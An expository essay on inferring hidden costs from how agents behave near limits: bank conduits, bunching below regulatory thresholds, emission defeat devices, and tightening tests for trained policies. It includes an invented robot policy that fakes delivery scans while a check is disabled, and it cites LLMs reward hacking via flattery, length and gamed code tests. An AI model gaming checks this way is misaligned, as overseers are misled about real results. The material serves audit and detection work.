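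The amount of capital a bank needed to guarantee asset-backed commercial paper depended on the wording of the guarantee. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, explain that a credit guarantee required as much capital as holding the assets directly. For a liquidity guarantee, which lapsed if the assets defaulted, US regulators required no capital until 2004 and then a tenth of the usual amount. But banks defined default so that the commercial paper would almost always fall due first, so the liquidity guarantee protected investors from nearly the same losses as a credit guarantee.

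Kisin and Manela (2016), in *The shadow cost of bank capital requirements*, applied Anderson and Sallee's idea to these guarantees. Let θ be the share of a bank's assets in conduits, and α the extra yearly cost per dollar of funding assets there. K is the bank's reported capital ratio, and K_θ is how fast it rises with θ. At an interior choice, where a bank has moved some of its assets but not all,

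$$\alpha=\lambda K_\theta,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{\alpha}{K_\theta}.$$

Suppose a bank has $1 trillion in assets, all with the same risk weight, and capital equal to 9% of them. If it moves 1% of the assets into a conduit under the later rule, 0.9% of its total assets drop out of the calculation. The reported ratio rises from 9% to about 9.08%, so K_θ is about 0.081. If funding the assets there costs an extra 0.025% a year, λ is 0.00025/0.081, or about 0.0031. Raising the required ratio by one percentage point would then cost the bank 0.0031 × 0.01 × $1 trillion, or about $31 million a year.

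In a presentation of the study, Kisin and Manela (2015) identify 18 US banking groups that used the loophole. Their capital ratio averaged 9.0% on one main measure, compared with 13.3% for other groups, so they were closer to the legal minimum. On average, they held only about 1% to 3% of their assets in conduits, so they could have moved more. The method also assumes that borrowers did not care whether a conduit funded their loans.

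The estimated cost for all participating banks combined was about $220 million a year per percentage point of required capital. In *The Shadow Cost of Bank Capital Requirements*, a summary of the research, Manela puts the average at $14 million per bank, or 0.4% of annual profits.

The estimates of λ were similar across banks, ranging from 0.0021 to 0.0036. Citibank and the much smaller FNB Omaha had almost the same value (0.0031 and 0.0030), although their implied yearly costs were $50.7 million and $0.39 million. The formula uses the same market-wide α for every bank, so λ is a poor guide to how heavily each one relied on the loophole.

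The cost of the loophole was also harder to measure than its effect on the capital ratio. Kisin and Manela set α equal to the after-tax difference between the interest rates on conduits' commercial paper and ordinary financial commercial paper. This measure could miss other costs, such as the risk of having to take the assets back in a crisis. In the example, a 1% yearly chance of an extra cost equal to 2.5% of the amount moved would double both α and λ. Kisin and Manela therefore calculated an upper bound that allows for error in α. In the 2015 presentation, the bound was about $1 billion a year for all the banks combined. Manela's summary gives $140 million for the average bank, ten times the main estimate.

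### Where the losses fell

Conduits had issued about $1.3 trillion of commercial paper by July 2007. In August, investors became worried about the assets behind it and stopped renewing the debt. Outside investors would have suffered the losses if the conduits had really taken risk away from the banks, but Acharya and colleagues found that every investor with a liquidity guarantee was repaid in full and only 2.5% of all the paper defaulted. They estimate that commercial banks lost $68 billion to $204 billion, assuming losses of 5% to 15% on the assets.

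These losses cover banks in several countries, while the $220 million is the yearly cost of a small rule change for US participants, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Still, the shadow price measured what a stricter rule would cost the banks, and a low price did not show that the banks were safe.

Besides the price, Acharya and colleagues had stronger evidence that banks were avoiding the rules. Banks with less capital relative to their total assets issued more of the paper that reduced their capital requirements, but there was no such relationship for paper without this benefit. In Spain and Portugal, where regulators did not allow the reduction, banks did not sponsor conduits. These comparisons show how the activity changed with the regulatory advantage, which a single value of λ cannot show.

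Manela suggests one way to use a low shadow price as a warning. If real capital is expensive but a higher requirement would cost a bank little, the bank must have a cheap way to raise its reported ratio. Suppose each percentage point of real capital costs a bank $300 million a year, but each percentage point of the requirement costs it only $30 million. The bank is behaving as if one point of real capital could satisfy ten points of the requirement. Manela reports a ratio of this size even when assuming that tax is the only extra cost of real capital, which makes real capital fairly cheap.

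This comparison requires a separate estimate of the cost of honest compliance, because otherwise a low λ could just mean that capital is cheap. Kisin and Manela also calculated λ from a loophole they already knew about, so an auditor using the comparison to find an unknown loophole would have to estimate λ another way, such as from prices, as Jacobsen did.

### What the method can recover

If a firm does not use a loophole, or has exhausted it, the loophole's cost per unit of relief gives only a bound on λ:

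| What the firm does | What the loophole's cost reveals |
|---|---|
| Does not use the loophole | λ is no higher than the cost, if starting to use it is free |
| Uses it and could use more or less | λ equals the cost |
| Has used all it is allowed | λ is at least as high as the cost |

A fixed setup cost weakens the bound in the top row. A bank that would save $1 million a year through a conduit won't set one up if doing so costs $2 million a year, even though the loophole's running cost is below the bank's λ. Kisin and Manela include a fixed cost in their model, and this cost may help explain why banks that used the loophole were about 100 times as large as the average US banking group.

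An auditor who doesn't know about the loophole cannot fill in this table. The reported capital ratio would not reveal the loophole, because the guarantees kept that ratio up. The auditor would have to find the guarantees or measure the banks' capital against all the assets whose risks the banks still carried.

### Bunching below a threshold

Another way to study firms from outside is to look for bunching, an unusually large number of cases just inside a limit. Henrik Kleven's review *Bunching* (2016) describes two kinds of limit that can cause it. At a kink, the cost of each further unit rises, as when income enters a higher tax bracket. At a notch, the total cost jumps as soon as someone crosses the line. Researchers estimate how many cases there would be without the limit, usually from the smooth pattern further away, and subtract that number from the actual count:

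$$\text{excess}=\text{observed cases}-\text{expected cases}.$$

If the pattern predicts 30 banks with assets between $9 billion and $10 billion but there are 45, the excess is 15 banks, or 50% of the predicted number.

The count is closely related to a frozen-policy curve. If a regulator lowered a $10 billion threshold to $9 billion before any bank could react, all 45 banks would exceed the new threshold. As with the courier who carried 9.9 kg on every trip, this would not show that any of them had cheated.

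The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 created notches by imposing stricter rules on US banks with more than $10 billion in assets, and even stricter rules on those with more than $50 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2022) found an excess of banks just below both thresholds. It found no such excess before the law, or at round numbers with no legal significance, such as $20 billion and $40 billion. After Congress relaxed many of the rules in 2018, the excess fell significantly. Together, these comparisons are strong evidence that banks were responding to the law.

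Alvero and colleagues then used the size of the excess to estimate what the rules cost. Crossing $10 billion was equivalent to a tax of 0.41% on annual profits, and crossing $50 billion added 0.11%. With profits of 1.6% of assets, a $50 billion bank would pay

$$\$50\ \text{billion}\times 0.016\times 0.0052\approx \$4.2\ \text{million a year}.$$

Banks' own surveys usually gave much higher costs, perhaps because banks wanted to persuade regulators to relax the rules.

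Even a small cost can cause visible bunching, because a bank loses little profit by being slightly smaller than its ideal size. Suppose a bank that is a fraction x below its ideal size loses x²/2 of its profit. To avoid a 0.41% tax, it would shrink by up to about 9%, so every bank with an ideal size between $10 billion and about $11 billion would move to just under the threshold. If shrinking cost four times as much, only banks with ideal sizes up to about $10.5 billion would do so, and the bunching would be roughly half as large even though the rule cost the same. To estimate a rule's cost from bunching, researchers must therefore know how much it costs banks to adjust their size, just as the loophole method requires knowing the cost of using the loophole.

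The estimate also depends on the expected distribution. Alvero and colleagues assumed that bank sizes would otherwise follow a power law, in which the number of banks falls steadily as size increases, but they obtained similar results with another distribution. Imperfect control over size or income can also blur the pattern. The model in *Diffuse Bunching with Frictions* (Anagol, Davids and colleagues, 2022) allows for taxpayers who cannot hit a target income exactly, so their incomes spread out around the threshold.

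### Why bunching does not prove cheating

A bank can legally stay below the threshold by actually shrinking to $9.9 billion, but a bank that hid assets to report the same figure would look identical in the count. From 1990 to 2001, the car fleets of Ford, General Motors and Chrysler averaged less than 0.2 mpg above the fuel-economy standard, while Honda's averaged almost 4 mpg above it. Jacobsen found evidence that the three companies changed their prices to sell a more efficient mix of cars. Their closeness to the standard did not distinguish this real improvement from the use of flexible-fuel credits.

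Better measurement can also create apparent bunching. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (He, 2026) simulated markets of 80 firms that learned by trial and error how much risk to take under a legal limit of 0.58. The regulator observed an imprecise score of each firm's true risk. The simulation counted the firms whose true risk was no more than 0.045 below the limit, and separately counted the firms whose score fell in that range.

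| Type of rule | Share with true risk near the limit | Share with score near the limit | Share using the loophole | Consumer harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague, fixed | 0.367 | 0.281 | 0.145 | 0.175 |
| Precise, fixed | 0.411 | 0.403 | 0.114 | 0.202 |
| Precise, updated by the regulator | 0.409 | 0.399 | 0.122 | 0.194 |
| Precise, set by a learning regulator | 0.382 | 0.375 | 0.133 | 0.183 |
| Precise, updated, with varied audits and outcome checks | 0.380 | 0.373 | 0.126 | 0.177 |

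Replacing the vague rule with a precise one raised the share of scores near the limit by 12 percentage points, but the share of firms whose true risk was near it rose by only 4 points. An observer who saw only the scores would have greatly overestimated how much firms' behaviour had changed. Precise rules in this model also made scores more accurate and helped firms copy profitable strategies from one another.

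Bunching was also a poor indicator of how often the loophole was used, a separate strategy that met the coded rule but caused more harm. The loophole was most common under the vague rule, where bunching in true risk was lowest, and least common under the precise fixed rule, where bunching was highest. Consumer harm rose with bunching, but this result depends on payoffs that the simulation assumed rather than estimated from real firms.

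Among the precise rules, the version with the least harm varied how it applied audits and intervened when outcome checks showed signs of actual harm, without increasing the expected number of audits. In a smaller set of runs, harm was 0.177 with both measures, 0.179 without the variation in audits, and 0.197 without the outcome checks.

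## How to run a tightening test and read its curve

A tightening test is best used to choose which policies to examine more closely. To decide whether a policy is exploiting the limit, a tester still needs an independent measure of the true outcome. No known study validates the procedure below as a whole, but most of its steps guard against errors that distorted the experiments and audits described earlier.

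Suppose a robot has 100 minutes to deliver parcels. Its score is the number of parcels it scans as delivered before the deadline, and the true outcome is the number that customers receive.

### The procedure

1. Write down what changes and what stays fixed. Here the deadline moves, while the clock, the scanning rules and the parcels stay the same. Note whether the policy receives the new deadline as an input, because it may then replan without retraining. Decide in advance whether a collapse or unusual resilience would count as suspicious.
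2. Choose small steps on both sides of the limit, such as 90, 95, 98, 102, 105 and 110 minutes. Several steps can reveal a kink or a sudden drop that a single step would miss.
3. Run the frozen policy at every limit with the same parcels and random events, then run it again at 100 minutes. If the score does not recover, something other than the limit has changed.
4. Retrain at every limit. Then test each trained policy at every limit it meets, because a policy trained for 95 minutes may turn out to be the best one for 100.
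5. Record the score, the true outcome, the time used and which parcels still count. Score lost parcels as zero instead of dropping them, to avoid survivor bias.
6. Repeat the training with different random seeds and report intervals.
7. Run a benign policy that also uses the whole limit, and put it through the same steps.

Step 4 matters because a frozen policy may fail at a task that no policy could complete. *Debugging a Policy*, a framework for testing trained policies, counts a failure as a bug only if some other policy does better. Finding a better policy doesn't always require full retraining. Sievers, Eisenhut and Hoffmann (2026), in *Policy Comparison Oracles for Action Policy Testing*, compare a policy with earlier versions from its own training. If any of these does better at 95 minutes, the frozen policy's failure there was avoidable.

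Step 6 can require many training runs. Suppose the scores of retrained policies have a standard deviation of 10% of the average. With ten seeds at each limit, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 10% × √(2/10), or about 4.5%. That is nearly as large as the 5% loss the tester may be trying to measure. Reducing the error to 1% would take 200 seeds per limit. A tester who can't train that many policies can use a larger step for the retrained policies, which gives a clearer result but less information about the slope right at the limit.

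### The same approach applied to cars

European investigators use a similar procedure to look for defeat devices, software that weakens a car's emission controls outside the official test. Clairotte, Valverde and colleagues (2018), in *Joint Research Centre 2017 light-duty vehicles emissions testing*, first ran the standard laboratory test to rule out a malfunction, then changed the conditions slightly. If a car's nitrogen oxide emissions rose above 1.5 times the legal limit, they marked it for further investigation.

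Two of their 15 cars, a Skoda Yeti and a Volkswagen Tiguan, had the same engine and the same known defeat device. The researchers tested both before and after a mandatory recall in which Volkswagen reprogrammed them. The figures are multiples of the legal limit:

| Car | Standard test | Altered test |
|---|---|---|
| Yeti before recall | 0.7 | 2.1 (different opening section) |
| Yeti after recall | 1.1 | 2.1 |
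| Tiguan before recall | 0.6 | 0.7 (speeds 10% higher) |
| Tiguan after recall | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The altered test missed the device in the Tiguan, although that car emitted 3.1 to 4.1 times the limit on the road. It flagged the Yeti just as strongly after reprogramming as before. If the recall removed the device, the reading of 2.1 was not specific to the device. The Yeti's second tests took place a year after the first, so wear may also have affected the later results. The reprogrammed car is still a useful benign control, because without it an investigator might have attributed the whole increase to the device.

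Bernard, German and colleagues (2019), in *Catching Defeat Devices*, also return a car to the official conditions after changing them. If its emissions stay high, they treat this as highly suspicious. If emissions are high both inside and outside the official conditions, they suspect a malfunction instead. A robot's score could stay low after the deadline returns to 100 minutes for a simpler reason, such as a worn battery, which the tester should rule out first.

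### An easier situation should not cause a failure

Loosening the limit allows another check, which needs no separate measure of the true outcome. A policy that succeeds in a hard situation but fails in an easier version of it has a fault. Eniser, Gros and colleagues (2022), in *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations*, developed this monotonicity check for policies trained in simulation.

They call situation t a relaxation of situation s if, for every policy that starts in s, some policy starting in t succeeds at least whenever the first one does under the same random events. Removing an obstacle or postponing a deadline has this effect. Let P(π, s) be the probability that policy π fails from s, and P\*(s) the lowest failure probability any policy can achieve there. If π fails more often in the easier situation, then

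$$P^*(t)\;\le\;P^*(s)\;\le\;P(\pi,s)\;<\;P(\pi,t).$$

So some other policy does better than π in t. For example, if the robot fails in 20% of runs with a 95-minute deadline but in 30% with a 100-minute deadline, at least 10 of those 30 percentage points are avoidable. The proof holds for any cause, such as a loophole, poor training or a programming error.

Eniser and colleagues tried the check on three games. In a simulated highway, they could also work out exactly which situations made the policy fail more often than necessary. There were 589, and the check found an average of 553 of them (94%). In a moon-landing game, at least half of the test situations where the policy failed were impossible to survive, so a tester who only counted failures would have blamed the policy for many it could not have prevented.

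The two situations should differ only slightly. The check detects a problem only when the policy succeeds in the harder situation and fails in the easier one, which is unlikely if one is much harder than the other. Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing*, later automated the choice of comparison situations and found bugs much faster than existing search-based methods.

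To save time, a tester can run each version once with the same random events. A failure in the easier version is then avoidable for those events, but the decision behind it might still be the best on average. This seldom mattered in the moon-landing game, where 98% of the problems found this way remained problems when the researchers varied the random events.

A policy can pass the check and still be exploiting a loophole. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for testing trained policies, describes such relations as necessary but not sufficient for correctness. A robot that scans parcels it never delivers can score just as well with 105 minutes as with 100, so it passes. A collapse in its score at 95 minutes would not violate the rule either, because a shorter deadline makes the task harder.

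### An invented audit of two policies

In this invented example, the depot's software checks that the robot is at the customer's address whenever it scans a parcel. A flaw switches the check off for the last five minutes before the deadline.

Policy A delivers 20 parcels but scans only 12 of them on the way. In the last five minutes it scans the other 8 and 40 more that are still on board. Policy B delivers 60 parcels and scans each one correctly, but it leaves a large apartment building until the end and delivers 45 of the parcels there after minute 95. An auditor cuts the time limit by 5%, from 100 minutes to 95, and every run stops at the deadline.

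| Run | A's score | A's parcels received | B's score | B's parcels received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 minutes | 60 | 20 | 60 | 60 |
| 95 minutes, frozen | 12 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| 95 minutes, retrained | 58 | 20 | 57.5 | 57.5 |

With the policies frozen, A loses 80% of its score and B loses 75%, so their proportional sensitivities are 16 and 15. After retraining, A does its false scanning between minutes 90 and 95, and B visits the apartment building earlier. Their sensitivities fall to 0.67 and 0.83, both below the bound of 1 for an optimal policy. Each lost minute now lowers the score by 0.4 parcels for A and 0.5 for B, so A, the exploiter, again has the lower shadow price.

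Only the number of parcels received distinguishes the two policies. At 100 minutes, A has scanned 40 parcels that no customer received, while customers have received every parcel B scanned. The auditor should make this comparison at the time limit each policy was trained for. In the frozen run at 95 minutes, customers receive more parcels from A than from B, because the early deadline cuts B's route short.

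The list of lost parcels can also show the auditor where to look. *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* (Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues, 2025) defines a fault as a decision that takes a policy from a situation where it could still guarantee safety to one where it no longer can. If a car turns a corner and 27 steps later accelerates towards a wall, the fault is the decision to accelerate, not the turn. Applied to the deadline, this definition would lead the auditor to B's decision to visit other addresses before the apartment building, which is an ordinary choice of route. For A, the auditor would find that the robot had postponed its scans until the address check was off.

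### From a collapse to a probability

When no outcome measure is available, a collapse can change only the probability that a policy is exploiting. Let p be the share of exploiters before the test, e the share of exploiters that collapse, and h the share of honest policies that collapse. Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{exploiting}\mid\text{collapse})=\frac{p\,e}{p\,e+(1-p)\,h}.$$

Suppose, using invented rates, that 100 of 1,000 policies are exploiters, and that a frozen test makes 80% of exploiters and 40% of honest policies collapse. The test then flags 80 exploiters and 360 honest policies, so 18% of the flagged policies are exploiters. This is higher than the original 10%, but most of the flagged policies are still honest.

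Benign controls could improve the result by showing which collapses are ordinary. An auditor might learn, for instance, to disregard collapses caused by one large delivery at the end of a route. If this cut the share of honest policies flagged to 10%, the test would flag 90 of them, and the probability that a flagged policy is an exploiter would rise to 80/170, or 47%. But the stricter rule might also miss more exploiters. If it flagged 60% of them instead of 80%, the probability would be 60/150, or 40%.

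The rates are uncertain. If 2 of 20 benign controls collapse, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% interval is about 1% to 32%. If 80% of exploiters collapse, the probability of exploitation could then range from about 22% to 88%.

The starting share matters just as much. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) tracked language models as they learned to exploit their reward. The share of exploitative answers reached 26% for flattery, 40% for excessive length and 42% for gaming code tests. These are shares of answers, not of policies, but they suggest that a starting share of 10% could be far too low for a heavily optimised system. With a starting share of 42% and the first pair of invented rates, a collapse would raise the probability to 59%.

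A collapse can also be evidence against exploitation. If the loophole still works under a shorter deadline, perhaps only 5% of exploiters collapse. If 40% of honest policies collapse, then seeing a collapse would lower the probability of exploitation from 10% to 1.4%.

### What an honest report contains

A reader should be able to see from the report what the tester changed, how the policy responded and how precise the result is. An entry for policy B might look like this, with invented results for a looser limit added:

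| Item | 95 minutes | 100 minutes | 105 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen score | 15 | 60 | 60 |
| Retrained score | 57.5 | 60 | 62 |
| Parcels received after retraining | 57.5 | 60 | 62 |
| Minutes used after retraining | 95 | 100 | 105 |
| Parcels lost by the frozen policy | 45, all at one building | – | 0 |

A full report would add an interval and the number of seeds for each score, the same rows for the benign policy, and both one-sided shadow prices. B loses 0.5 parcels for each minute removed and gains 0.4 for each minute added, so a correct multiplier must lie between 0.4 and 0.5 parcels per minute.

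If the training log records a multiplier of 0.45 parcels per minute, it agrees with the measured curve. The report should give the multiplier with its unit and state whether the software rescaled the reward, whether it capped the multiplier, and whether the multiplier had settled by the end of training. If the logged value is well outside the range between the two measured shadow prices, the tester should trust the measured ones and look for the cause of the discrepancy.

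Intervals are often missing from published evaluations. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. If an auditor tries 20 independent changes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. The report should therefore list every change the auditor tried, including those that had no effect.

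Ulurmak and Kurban also caution that a symptom does not identify the mechanism behind it. A report that calls policy A an exploiter should therefore include the count of parcels received or a record of the false scans.

### Two objections

The tightening test is largely unnecessary for detecting exploitation if the tester needs an independent outcome measure anyway. Counting the parcels that customers received would have exposed policy A without changing the deadline.

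The test can still save work when measuring outcomes takes a lot of effort. Among the 1,000 invented policies, an auditor who measured outcomes only for the 440 that collapsed would still find 80 of the 100 exploiters. The auditor would miss the other 20, and so should also measure outcomes for a random sample of the policies that did not collapse.

An outcome measure can also miss problems that a change in conditions reveals. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) examined 192 robot failures. Checks of the final result mainly caught unfinished tasks and actions in the wrong order, while comparisons between related situations caught more problems with how the robots moved and handled objects, including some where the robot still reached its goal. Similarly, policy B delivers every parcel at 100 minutes, but the tightening test shows that a five-minute delay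 would make it miss most of its deliveries.

The second objection is that developers may start training policies to pass the test. A measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). Suppose a developer rejects every policy whose frozen score falls by more than 10% at 95 minutes. Honest policies must then make nearly all their deliveries by minute 95, so the developer has in effect moved the deadline. An exploiter can adapt too, as the job-splitter did by making its jobs slightly shorter.

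Clairotte and colleagues leave the list of altered conditions open so that carmakers cannot predict it, and they reserve a category for surprise tests. Under the European Commission's draft Euro 7 rules for vehicles, authorities would also have to apply dedicated screening tests for manipulation. A tester of trained policies could publish one standard step to keep results comparable and choose the other steps at random after training ends.

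The outcome measure needs the same protection. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* recommends using a protected measure of task quality to decide when to stop optimising. But if developers use the outcome measure for this, they select policies that do well on it, so the final audit should use a different measure. For example, auditors could call a random sample of customers instead of reading the depot's delivery records.
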